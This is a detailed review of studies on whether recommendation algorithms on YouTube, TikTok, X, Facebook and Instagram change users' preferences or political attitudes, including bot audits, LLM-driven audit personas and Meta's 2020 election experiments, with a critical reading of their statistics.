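The "bubble" here describes a list of videos. The accounts left it because the researchers had scripted them to watch 40 debunking videos, which someone who believes the moon landing was faked may not want to do.

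### Bots that copy a real person's history

Few people watch 100 political videos from one side for 30 seconds each. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the viewing histories of real people instead. Four bots watched the same 60 videos that a person had watched, in the same order. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos in that person's history, while the other three followed the recommender. Of those three, one took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage. The researchers did this for 125 people, 93 of whom came from a group that watched a lot of far-right video.

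On average, the bots that followed the recommender watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for centrists and larger for people with more far-right videos in their history. The bots' viewing didn't become more extreme over time.

The experiment helps explain why, in the browsing records, people who watch several far-right videos in a row go on to watch more of them. Bots that copied such a burst and then followed the recommender watched less partisan videos than the people they had copied. YouTube's immediate reaction to the burst therefore doesn't seem to explain the later viewing, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that bursts are a sign of a change in what the user wants.

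Like the browsing records, this design can't show whether YouTube helped create those wants. The researchers define a user's preference as the gap between what the person and the bot watched, so a taste that came from earlier recommendations would count entirely as the person's own. The real histories also include videos people found through recommendations. The result is still good evidence that YouTube's recommender in early 2023 wasn't pulling these viewers further than they were already going.

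A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations stop reflecting an old interest, which the researchers call "forgetting time". Bots copied a far-right viewer's history for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still contained a few far-right ones after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the change.

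Forgetting time matters when designing a washout period. A person who lost all interest in far-right videos overnight and watched five other videos a day would still see far-right videos in the sidebar for about a week and on the homepage for at least 18 days. The real delay may differ because the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

### Why audits and user studies disagree

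Several audits have found that following YouTube's recommendations leads towards partisan or conspiratorial videos, but the records of real viewers show that few people reach such videos that way. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to explain why an algorithm that favours extreme content doesn't drive its consumption. The simulation has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. The two extreme topics have the fewest items and appeal strongly to only a few users. For each user, a simple recommender finds the ten users with the most similar histories and offers 20 items based on what those ten consumed.

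When the simulated users chose among the 20 at random, the recommender offered them more and more extreme items, whatever they started with. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users chose by their own preferences, they consumed extreme items less often than when choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender. The likely mechanism is that random choosers sometimes pick a niche item, which makes them resemble the niche's few fans, so the system offers more of what those fans like. Most users who choose by preference never pick the niche item that starts this process.

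Nothing in the model depends on politics, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that videos about Japanese carpentry might show the same pattern. They present the model as something like an existence proof and didn't try it with other settings. It also doesn't fit every finding, because bots that picked at random from YouTube's real sidebar in 2023 did not drift towards extremes. Since the simulated users' preferences never change, the model cannot show whether recommendations can change preferences.

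An audit can correctly describe the recommendations a bot reaches even if almost no users would reach them. Suppose that every menu of recommendations contains one item more partisan than the rest. A bot scripted to choose the most partisan item will do so five times in a row. A user who chooses it one time in twenty, independently each time, will do so five times in a row with probability (1/20)⁵, or about three in ten million.

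But users differ. If one user in a thousand takes the most partisan item half the time, each of these users has about a 3% chance of taking it five times in a row, since (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. This small group would raise the overall rate to about three in 100,000, roughly a hundred times higher than without it, and would make up nearly everyone who reaches the end of the path. An audit can't show whether such a group exists or how big it is.

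Defenders of audits argue that what a platform offers matters even if few people take it up. A bot can show what an unusually susceptible user would see, without putting a real person at risk. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) adds that automated audits reveal an algorithm's baseline, which users' own activity would otherwise obscure. Audits can also test a platform's controls. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) examines TikTok's "Not Interested" button, which users often suspect does little. It cautions that a change large enough for an audit to detect may still fall short of what users expect.

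The main advantage of an audit is that it doesn't need the platform's permission. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) points out that this makes audits an independent way to check compliance with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act. But platforms can still hinder audits. YouTube's data interface no longer offers the functions that many early audits relied on, and a platform can suspend accounts it recognizes as automated.

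### Recent audits of TikTok and X

Audit findings can go out of date quickly. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat TikTok audits that were up to three and a half years old. Following a creator had affected recommendations most in one of the original audits, but watching a video had the largest effect in the new one. The conclusions could also change completely depending on the metric. After requesting the accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law, the researchers found that the recommender may have ignored some of the bots' likes and follows. The follow button on TikTok's website didn't seem to work even for ordinary accounts. Researchers who assume such clicks registered could wrongly conclude that following has little effect.

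For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, used each video's description and transcript to classify whether the video matched the account's assigned interest. When a video matched, the account watched all of it, liked it and bookmarked it. One set of 32 accounts trained on 25 videos about a divisive topic, then scrolled for about an hour a day over 15 days. These accounts also watched and liked any cooking videos they came across.

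TikTok's response depended heavily on the topic. The eight accounts simulating an interest in US politics received 5,117 political videos in total. The same number of accounts for each of the other topics received 735 videos on flat-earth theory, 126 on vaccines and 6 on climate change. Cooking videos gradually took over the feeds for those three topics but stayed at about a quarter of the political feeds. This is close to the opposite of a rabbit hole for misinformation, though the reason is unclear. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains it, because hashtags about vaccines are roughly as popular as those about US politics.

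Four more accounts showed equal interest in left-wing and right-wing politics, and TikTok sent them mostly left-leaning videos. Some audits from the 2024 US election had found a skew to the right. Either the algorithm or the supply of popular videos could have changed in between, and four accounts can't show which did.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model more of the decisions in their study of X, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each account was assigned one of 14 personas, whose age, gender, race, home city, education and political type were drawn from census and survey data. For every post, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the persona's description and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies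 or ignore it. Each account split its time between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed.

| Content | Share of the Following feed | Relative change in For You | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +9% to +20% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +16% to +32% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% | −15% to +2% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32% | +24% to +42% |
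| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +14% to +70% |

The percentages in the third column are relative, so toxic posts increased from 3.9% to about 5.4% of the feed. The increase came from the left-leaning personas, whose For You feeds contained 80% more toxic content than their Following feeds, while the right-leaning personas had no detectable increase. For You also includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so these figures combine the effects of ranking and of a wider pool of posts.

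### Language models as stand-ins for users

Unlike a simple script, a language model can react to a post it has never seen in a way that seems to suit a particular kind of person. This creates a new validity problem, because its choices may reflect what the model associates with such people instead of what they do. If GPT-4o associates progressives with reading the replies to outrageous posts, X will show the progressive personas more outrage, and the 80% figure will partly reflect that association.

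The agents' instructions add another distortion. Morosini and colleagues prompted their agents to respond to at least one in every five posts so that X would have enough to learn from. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports an engagement rate of under 1% for real users on most platforms, so these agents were unusually active, even if the definitions of engagement don't match exactly.

Accuracy checks provide only limited evidence that automated accounts behave like real users. Pecher and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 350 videos that they had labelled by hand, and it identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90%. This shows that the model can recognize an anti-vaccine video, but not that a person who distrusts vaccines would watch that video to the end, like it and bookmark it every time. A better check would give real people and their simulated counterparts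 the same feed and compare what they do.

GPT-4o's biases matter less when researchers compare accounts than when they estimate what real users see. Morosini and colleagues also changed the age, gender or location that X could see or infer for some accounts, while leaving the persona's prompt alone. Any constant bias in GPT-4o's behaviour is then the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The average effects of these changes were mostly undetectable, but there were signs that the effects differed in direction between personas. The bias doesn't cancel in the same way when researchers estimate how much toxic content a typical progressive sees, and Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that it may have affected those levels. Using many accounts helps little, since all 80 copies of a persona share the same bias.

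Even a test account that perfectly imitated someone's present behaviour would not show how that person changes. Each agent's prompt stayed the same throughout, so three weeks on X could not alter the agent's politics. Researchers could let agents revise their views as they read, but the outcome would then depend on assumptions built into the language model about how feeds change people, which is the question in dispute.

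## Meta's 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Test accounts have no opinions to change, so measuring how a feed affects people requires randomly assigning real users to different feeds. The largest experiments of this kind ran on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election of November 2020. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics to change the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users. The changes greatly affected what people saw and sometimes how long they spent on the platforms, but researchers found almost no effect on political attitudes.

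### The collaboration and its common design

Two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose its 15 other members, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Meta put survey invitations at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020. Participants answered up to five surveys and let the researchers link their answers to records of their activity on the platform. The researchers then randomly chose which participants' feeds to change.

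The changes to feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes five surveys: two before the changes began, one in October, one just after the election and one in December. The researchers measured attitudes in the last two, while people still had the altered feeds. They did not measure attitudes again after the changes ended, so even a clear effect would not have been evidence of a lasting one.

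The team registered its hypotheses and methods before it had the data. It also adjusted for the number of outcomes it tested, because about one in twenty tests of a treatment with no effect will look statistically significant by chance.

| Treatment | Participants | Length | Effect on exposure or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months | Much less time on both platforms |
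| No reshared posts | Facebook users | 3 months | Less political news, about 5% less time |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook users | 3 months | Such posts fell from 54% to 36% of views |
| Fewer posts from untrustworthy sources | Facebook and Instagram users | Several months | Such posts fell by about 70% |
| No political ads | 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users | 6 weeks | Facebook users saw none, instead of 23 a week |
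| Account deactivated | 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users | 6 weeks, against 1 week for the control group | Daily use fell by about 83% |

### What happened when the feed changed

Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one is the most direct test of ranking by predicted engagement. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found that people who were switched to the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active on them. The switch did not detectably reduce their polarization, either in their feelings about the parties or in their opinions on issues, or change their political knowledge.

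The chronological feed was better than the ranked one in some ways and worse in others. Iyer reports that on Facebook it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. If these two changes affect people in opposite directions, they could partly cancel out. The ranking algorithm also still influenced these users' feeds indirectly, because their friends had ranked feeds, which affected what the friends saw and shared.

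Another group stopped seeing reshared posts. According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), they saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. They also knew less about recent news, although it is uncertain whether this would hold for Facebook users in general. Their opinions didn't detectably change. They spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group (64% more than the average American user, compared with 73% more for the control group: 1.64 / 1.73 = 0.95).

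Nyhan and colleagues tested whether Facebook polarizes users by surrounding them with people who agree with them. A Facebook classifier estimated each user's politics, and for the treatment group the researchers lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, groups and pages on the user's side, including nonpolitical posts. The average person in the control group saw 267 posts on a typical day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average person in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning, but the share from the other side also rose, from 21% to 28%.

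Time on Facebook didn't detectably change, and neither did any of the eight main measures of political attitudes. People in the treatment group were slightly more likely to like, share or comment on each like-minded post they saw. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that people seek out congenial content whatever the algorithm does. That would fit with wants that stay the same when the feed changes. However, the like-minded posts that still appeared despite such heavy demotion were presumably the ones Facebook expected people to like most, which alone could produce this result.

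In July 2026, the collaboration published *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that cut what people saw from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70%. This had no measurable effect on the outcomes the researchers had registered, even among people who had seen a lot of such content beforehand. Most people, though, saw little of it to begin with. In the like-minded experiment, sources that Facebook had identified as repeat offenders supplied 0.76% of the control group's views, or about two posts a day. If that is typical, a 70% cut removed fewer than one and a half posts a day.

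Political ads are a slightly different case because campaigns pay for them and help choose who sees them. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) replaced political ads with non-political ones for the six weeks before the election and found no detectable effects on polarization, knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, and 46% of those shown to the Facebook control group asked for donations, while only 26% tried to persuade. Fundraising ads are unlikely to change the politics of committed supporters, so removing those ads is unlikely to change their politics either.

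### Leaving the platform altogether

In the remaining experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*) offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram entirely for six weeks before election day. The control group got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison covers five weeks. Control group members whose phones the researchers tracked spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. People who left Facebook spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, so they replaced only part of their Facebook time with similar apps.

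Leaving Facebook reduced an index of political participation by 0.167 SD, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. It also lowered their knowledge of recent news by 0.098 SD. The effects on polarization were much smaller. Affective polarization fell by an estimated 0.031 SD among people who left Facebook (95% confidence interval −0.062 to almost exactly zero) and by 0.030 SD among those who left Instagram (−0.064 to 0.003). Neither result was significant after adjustment for multiple tests. The researchers could rule out effects on issue polarization larger than 0.04 SD in either direction.

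These results are weaker than those from 2018, when Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists ran a similar experiment with 2,897 Facebook users before the midterm elections. In that study, deactivation reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD, which was statistically significant, and affective polarization by 0.06 SD, which was not. The 2020 paper suggests that the results may differ because Facebook matters less during a presidential election, when political news is widespread, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

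The 2018 study found that a month off Facebook lowered a combined polarization index by 0.16 SD, and it is often cited as showing that Facebook polarizes people. The economist Tom Cunningham points out that the largest component of the index was a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People who had just spent a month off Facebook would have seen less of that news, whether or not their opinions had changed. Without this question, the effect is about half as large and no longer significant.

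The 2020 deactivation experiment also came closest to having a washout period. Meta restored everybody's accounts by 4 November, and the researchers surveyed people again in December. They found no significant differences in affective polarization, trust in the election or opinions of Donald Trump. Since they had found none in November either, the December results are little evidence of how long such effects last.

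One effect lasted after the payments ended. In the following weeks, people who had left Facebook spent 23% less time on it than the control group, and people who had left Instagram spent 15% less time there. Allcott and colleagues note that the 2018 study found a similar drop. This looks more like a lasting change in what people want than anything in the attitude data does, although it would mean that they wanted the platform less.

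It has several possible explanations. A habit may have lapsed, or people may have discovered that they felt better without Facebook. A later paper from the collaboration found that leaving it improved an index of emotional state by 0.060 SD. People who had left also trusted political information on Facebook slightly less. Or the feed may have been worse when they returned, because the recommender had no data on their clicks from those six weeks. Only some of these are changes in what people want, and none can be attributed to ranking, because deactivation also removed friends' posts, groups and ads.

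### What the null results exclude

In the three feed experiments published in 2023, the 95% confidence intervals for affective polarization extended about 0.03 SD either side of zero. Cunningham estimates that participants answered the surveys about six weeks into the treatment, on average. An effect of 0.03 SD is about 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. By comparison, the average gap between Americans' warmth toward their own party and toward the other party rose from about 25 points in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, or 1.08 SD.

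Nyhan and colleagues say more cautiously that their own experiment can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more. That figure has to cover all eight attitude measures, including the least precise, which concerned votes and opinions of candidates. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero.

This is strong evidence that rearranging people's feeds would not quickly make them less hostile to the other party. It also makes it unlikely that people's hostility depended on daily exposure to the ranking algorithm and would drop as soon as the algorithm was removed.

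The intervals are less impressive compared with the trend people want to explain. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues use as a benchmark. An effect of 0.03 SD would equal about 17 months of that growth.

If social media caused all the recent growth in polarization, and quitting only stopped a person from becoming more polarized, six weeks without it would make a difference of 0.021 × 6/52, or about 0.0024 SD. To detect this, an experiment would need a confidence interval about one-twelfth as wide. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, that would take roughly 150 times as many people. So if the effect disappears no faster than it built up, even experiments as large as Meta's are too small to test the theory that social media has slowly polarized the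 country.

The experiments also measured almost entirely political outcomes, so we can't tell from them whether the feed changed anyone's tastes in entertainment or hobbies, or whether it made people's clicks easier to predict, as Russell's argument requires.

### Scaling up from one user to a country

Cunningham argues that the total effect of social media on polarization could be 10 or 20 times larger than the effects these experiments measured.

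The first is depth. By his estimate, the changes to the feed reduced the political content people saw on Facebook by only about 15%, so the experiments tested a small part of what social media does. The second is duration, because six weeks is short compared with the years people have spent on these platforms. The third is breadth, because the experiments changed the feeds of individuals whose friends and relatives kept their usual feeds. If social media makes a whole family angrier about politics, one member who gets a calmer feed is still exposed to the others' anger. Politicians and journalists also respond to what spreads online, and their behaviour affects people who never log in.

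At 0.021 SD a year, polarization grows by about 0.3 SD in 15 years, roughly how long Facebook had existed by 2020. A tenfold multiplier would also turn 0.03 SD into 0.3 SD, so Cunningham concludes that the experiments are compatible with social media having caused all of the growth in that period.

The calculation shows only what the results are compatible with, because it multiplies the largest effect within the intervals, not the best estimate, which for the feed experiments was close to zero. If the true effect is zero, multiplying it by 20 still gives zero. Cunningham also says that the multiplier is a rough judgement.

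The deactivation experiment also weakens the argument from depth. People who left Facebook lost nearly all of it, rather than 15% of its political content, yet their affective polarization fell by only about 0.03 SD. Some spent more time on other social apps, but not enough to replace what they had lost. The argument from duration works only if each week's effects accumulate, and Nyhan and colleagues note that the effects of information on opinions are often temporary. The argument from breadth is harder to answer, because testing it would require changing the feeds of whole communities and comparing them with others.

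Cunningham doesn't think that social media caused most of the growth, but his reasons come from other evidence:

- Polarization had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed.
- From 1996 to 2012, it grew most among the groups that were least likely to use the internet.
- Americans get a lot of partisan news elsewhere, such as from cable television and talk radio. He guesses that social media supplies about a quarter of the political news they see.
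- Many other countries adopted social media without a similar rise in polarization.

These seem like good reasons to doubt that social media is the main cause, but they are less useful for judging recommenders. Social media companies adopted recommenders mainly in the 2010s, so most of the data on internet use comes from before engagement-ranked feeds were common. Recommenders could also have helped sustain a trend that began without them.

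### Other objections to the experiments

Bagchi and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2024, objected that Facebook had changed its ranking during the study. The company took emergency "break the glass" measures around the election to slow the spread of misinformation. According to Iyer's summary of another paper from the collaboration, views of misinformation that had spread widely through reshares fell to near zero in the two weeks before election day. The control group in the chronological-feed experiment may therefore have had a ranked feed with unusually little misinformation, which would make ranking look less harmful than it normally was.

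The comparison between the groups is still fair despite the emergency measures, since the researchers assigned people at random and both groups used Facebook in the same weeks. But the measures limit what one can conclude about Facebook at other times. The objection matters most for the experiments on ranking and misinformation. It matters less for the like-minded experiment, because like-minded sources supplied a stable share of the control group's feed, around 54%, throughout the treatment, so there was still plenty of that content to remove.

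Others object to Meta's role. Meta paid for the research, helped collect the data and wrote the code that first processed the raw records. According to the disclosures attached to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, several of the academics had also previously received research grants or fees from Meta. But the lead academics reviewed Meta's code and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block any results. Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but wrote that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

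This combination seems plausible. The safeguards make it hard to see how Meta could have hidden an effect in these experiments, but they do much less to rule out effects that other experiments might have found. For instance, every treatment in the table took something away from users, and none made a feed more partisan or introduced ranking to people who had never had it. Nyhan and colleagues say they chose to reduce like-minded content for ethical reasons, and acknowledge that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

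A third worry is that survey measures of political attitudes may change too slowly for any treatment to shift them in a few weeks, especially in a presidential election, when most people have made up their minds. But about 20% of the control group in the deactivation experiment reported voting differently from how they had said they would. Between 4 and 16 November, as the result became clear and Trump disputed it, Republicans' belief in the legitimacy of the election also fell substantially, while Democrats' rose. The surveys could therefore detect fast changes in at least one political attitude when something important happened. Feelings about the other party may be harder to change, but *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reports that a more targeted change to what people see can shift even those.

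Another finding from the collaboration seems to point the other way. Researchers compared the people who could have seen each political news story on Facebook, those who saw it, and those who clicked on it or responded. Liberals and conservatives became more separated at each stage, which Iyer's summary attributes to both algorithmic and social amplification. But the people who see a story differ from those who could have seen it partly because some log in more often and scroll further, so ranking may not explain the whole gap. The finding also concerns exposure, and attitudes did not change when the like-minded experiment reduced exposure of this kind.

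### Removing a feed after years of use

Everyone in these experiments already used Facebook or Instagram, most of them presumably for years, and this is the most serious limit on what the experiments can show about lasting change. Taking the ranked feed away from them tests whether its effects reverse within a few weeks, not whether the feed had changed them in the first place.

In the earlier model of weekly YouTube sessions, a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives each week, and after years of use the shift levels off at some total *T*. If researchers then remove the feed, *r*⁶ × *T* remains after six weeks, so the treatment and control groups differ by *T* × (1 − *r*⁶). If that difference is at most 0.03 SD, *T* is at most 0.03 / (1 − *r*⁶) SD.

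| Share of the shift that survives each week | Largest total effect that a limit of 0.03 SD allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 SD |
| 90% | 0.06 SD |
| 99% | 0.51 SD |

The experiments nearly settle the question if the feed's effects fade quickly, and the total effect on polarization is then tiny. But if the effects fade by only 1% a week, the same data are consistent with a total effect of half a standard deviation, which would be a large change in a person's politics. The experiments are therefore least able to detect lasting changes, which are the ones critics worry about most.

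Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the effects of earlier use or of exposure over many years, and they call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users. They found no sign that the treatment worked differently for people who had joined Facebook more recently, but this is weak evidence against such effects, because even a fairly new user may have had plenty of time to change. A better test would switch a ranked feed on for people who had not been using one. Researchers did this on X in 2023 and found effects on political attitudes that switching the algorithm off did not undo.

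## X in 2023, where switching the algorithm on and off had different effects

In 2023, X users could choose between two tabs, the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. This let outside researchers run an experiment without X's help, by paying people to stay on one tab. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this with 4,965 people in the United States for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one ended up slightly more conservative on several issues than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one made no detectable difference.

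### Two experiments at once

The polling company YouGov recruited people who said they used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, which randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. They could earn $2.50 by using that feed and returning for a second survey about seven weeks later, and 4,965 returned. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

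Before the experiment, 76% of participants used X's default ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment to one of the two feeds therefore produced four groups. Comparing the 580 people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one with the 626 who stayed on the chronological feed gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. Comparing the 1,841 who left the ranked feed with the 1,918 who kept it gives the effect of switching it off.

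| Outcome in the second survey | Switching on (95% confidence interval) | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Had not cut down on using X | +5.2 points (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 points |
| Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 points |
| No positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 points |
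| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects, and switching it on had modest ones. The second row measures how far people prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Scores seem to move in thirds, so a rise of 4.7 points would result if about one person in seven replaced one of their three priorities with one of these issues. Most of the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to test this reliably.

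Feelings about the parties didn't change in either experiment. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* describes an earlier experiment in which Twitter users said the kind of content the platform's ranking amplified made them feel worse about the other side. Such reactions may not accumulate much over seven weeks.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Meta researchers found no political effects because they only switched the algorithm off, after it had already influenced users. That may be true of some attitudes, but the X experiment does not support this explanation for affective polarization, which did not rise when X's algorithm was switched on.

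### How follows could keep an effect going

The proposed explanation for the asymmetry is that the ranked feed changes which accounts people follow, and that they keep following those accounts after the ranking stops.

The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both the ranked and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. The ranked feeds also had more posts by political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%) and fewer by news organizations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%). Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in the ranked feeds, so those feeds were more conservative only relative to the chronological ones.

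The researchers also collected lists of the accounts 2,387 participants followed, 556 of whom had started on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of conservative accounts in these lists by 0.17 SD (0.03 to 0.31) and the share of conservative activists by 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32). It had no detectable effect on follows of liberal accounts, even though the ranking promoted liberal activists about as much as conservative ones.

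These follows then changed the chronological feed as well. At the end of the experiment, the chronological "Following" tabs of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 9 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts than the tabs of people who had stayed on the chronological feed (2.6 to 15.5). That is 60% more, or roughly 24 posts in every 100 instead of 15. The researchers found no such difference before the experiment. However, only 599 participants ran the extension at the end. If a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the comparison covers only about 150 people.

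Data from people who switched the algorithm off fit the same explanation. They saw more posts from news organizations and fewer from liberal activists, but neither the conservative share of their feeds nor the kinds of accounts they followed detectably changed.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow might also explain why leaving a platform has had political effects when changing the feed has not, since people who leave no longer see those accounts. The evidence for that contrast is weak. In one of their two examples, the 2020 Facebook deactivation experiment, the estimated drop in support for Trump did not meet the researchers' preregistered threshold for significance.

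These findings don't show that X intended to make users more conservative. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking posts for attention. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the study's authors, says in T-invariant's *Social Networks* that the experiment can't distinguish deliberate promotion of conservative posts from promotion of whatever holds people's attention.

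### What "persistent" rests on

Gauthier and colleagues write that initial exposure to the algorithm has "persistent effects" on users' attitudes and on which accounts they follow. Others make stronger claims. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", and T-invariant describes the shift in views as irreversible.

However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on, then off again, and then answered a survey. The 580 people who switched it on were still supposed to be using it when they answered the second survey. The claim that the effect persists is an inference that combines two sets of people:

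1. Switching the algorithm on made chronological users more conservative by 0.12 SD.
2. People already on the ranked feed had presumably gone through a similar shift when they began using it.
3. Seven weeks without the ranked feed did not move them back.
4. The shift therefore outlasts the exposure.

The raw survey answers fit this story quite well.

| Group | People | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky |
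|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed chronological | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Switched on | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Stayed ranked | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Switched off | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The three groups that had used the ranked feed that summer gave similar answers, which differed from those of the group that had stayed on the chronological feed. But comparisons between the top two rows and the bottom two are not randomized, because people had chosen their own starting feeds.

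If the inference is right, we can estimate how much of the shift survived. The published figures for switching off imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 SD on the overall index. If the ranked feed had earlier moved its users by 0.12 SD, they lost at most about 0.03 SD in seven weeks. At least three quarters of the shift would then have survived, or about 96% or more per week. If the original shift was only 0.04 SD, the bottom of its interval, as little as a quarter may have survived.

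The second step of the inference is the weakest because nobody observed these people when they started using the ranked feed. An earlier study gives it some support, finding that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. But people who kept the default ranked feed may respond less to it than people who had opted out.

Switching the algorithm on was also probably not an "initial exposure" for most chronological users. The ranked feed was the default and people had to choose the chronological one, so most of them had probably seen the ranked feed before. If a first exposure has a lasting effect, many of them should have had that effect already, and switching the algorithm on again should have done less. They may have used the ranked feed too briefly for that, or used it when it promoted different accounts. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociology researcher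 who also commented for Science Media Centre Spain, notes that we can't learn from the study how the algorithm would affect somebody new to X.

Zhuravskaya's claims about duration are more cautious than the headline of her interview. She says the experiment "was not designed to measure very long-term effects" and that the researchers can't claim to know how long the effect lasts. But she also says participants kept the new follows after they returned to the chronological feed, although no group in the experiment was assigned to return to it.

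### Doubts about the switch-on effect

The most widely quoted result comes from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. Most of the results for individual questions have p-values near 0.02, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur about 2 times in 100 if the algorithm had no effect. The overall index, which combines the questions, has a lower p-value of 0.004. Using one index also reduces the worry that the researchers found something only because they tested many outcomes.

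Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With this many people, an estimate on the overall index had to reach about 0.08 SD to count as significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the experiment could only have missed it or overstated it. Gauthier and colleagues report that their budget determined the sample size, with no formal calculation beforehand.

The researchers asked about partisanship and feelings towards the parties in the first survey, but about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second. The "shift" in those views is therefore a difference between groups at the end, not an observed change in anyone's answers. Random assignment makes this a legitimate way to estimate an effect, and the estimates stay much the same after adjustment for partisanship and other characteristics. But measuring people's starting views directly would have helped to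 rule out the possibility that the 626 who stayed on the chronological feed already held different views by chance.

The decision to analyse the two starting groups separately raises a more serious doubt. The trial's public registration, Hodler (2023), *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, describes a single comparison between people assigned to the ranked feed and people assigned to the chronological one, and doesn't mention dividing them by the feed they had used before. Averaging the two published estimates, weighted by sample size, gives a rough answer to the registered question. Overall, the ranked feed made people an estimated 0.02 SD more conservative, but the interval of about −0.02 to 0.06 includes zero, so this is a null result.

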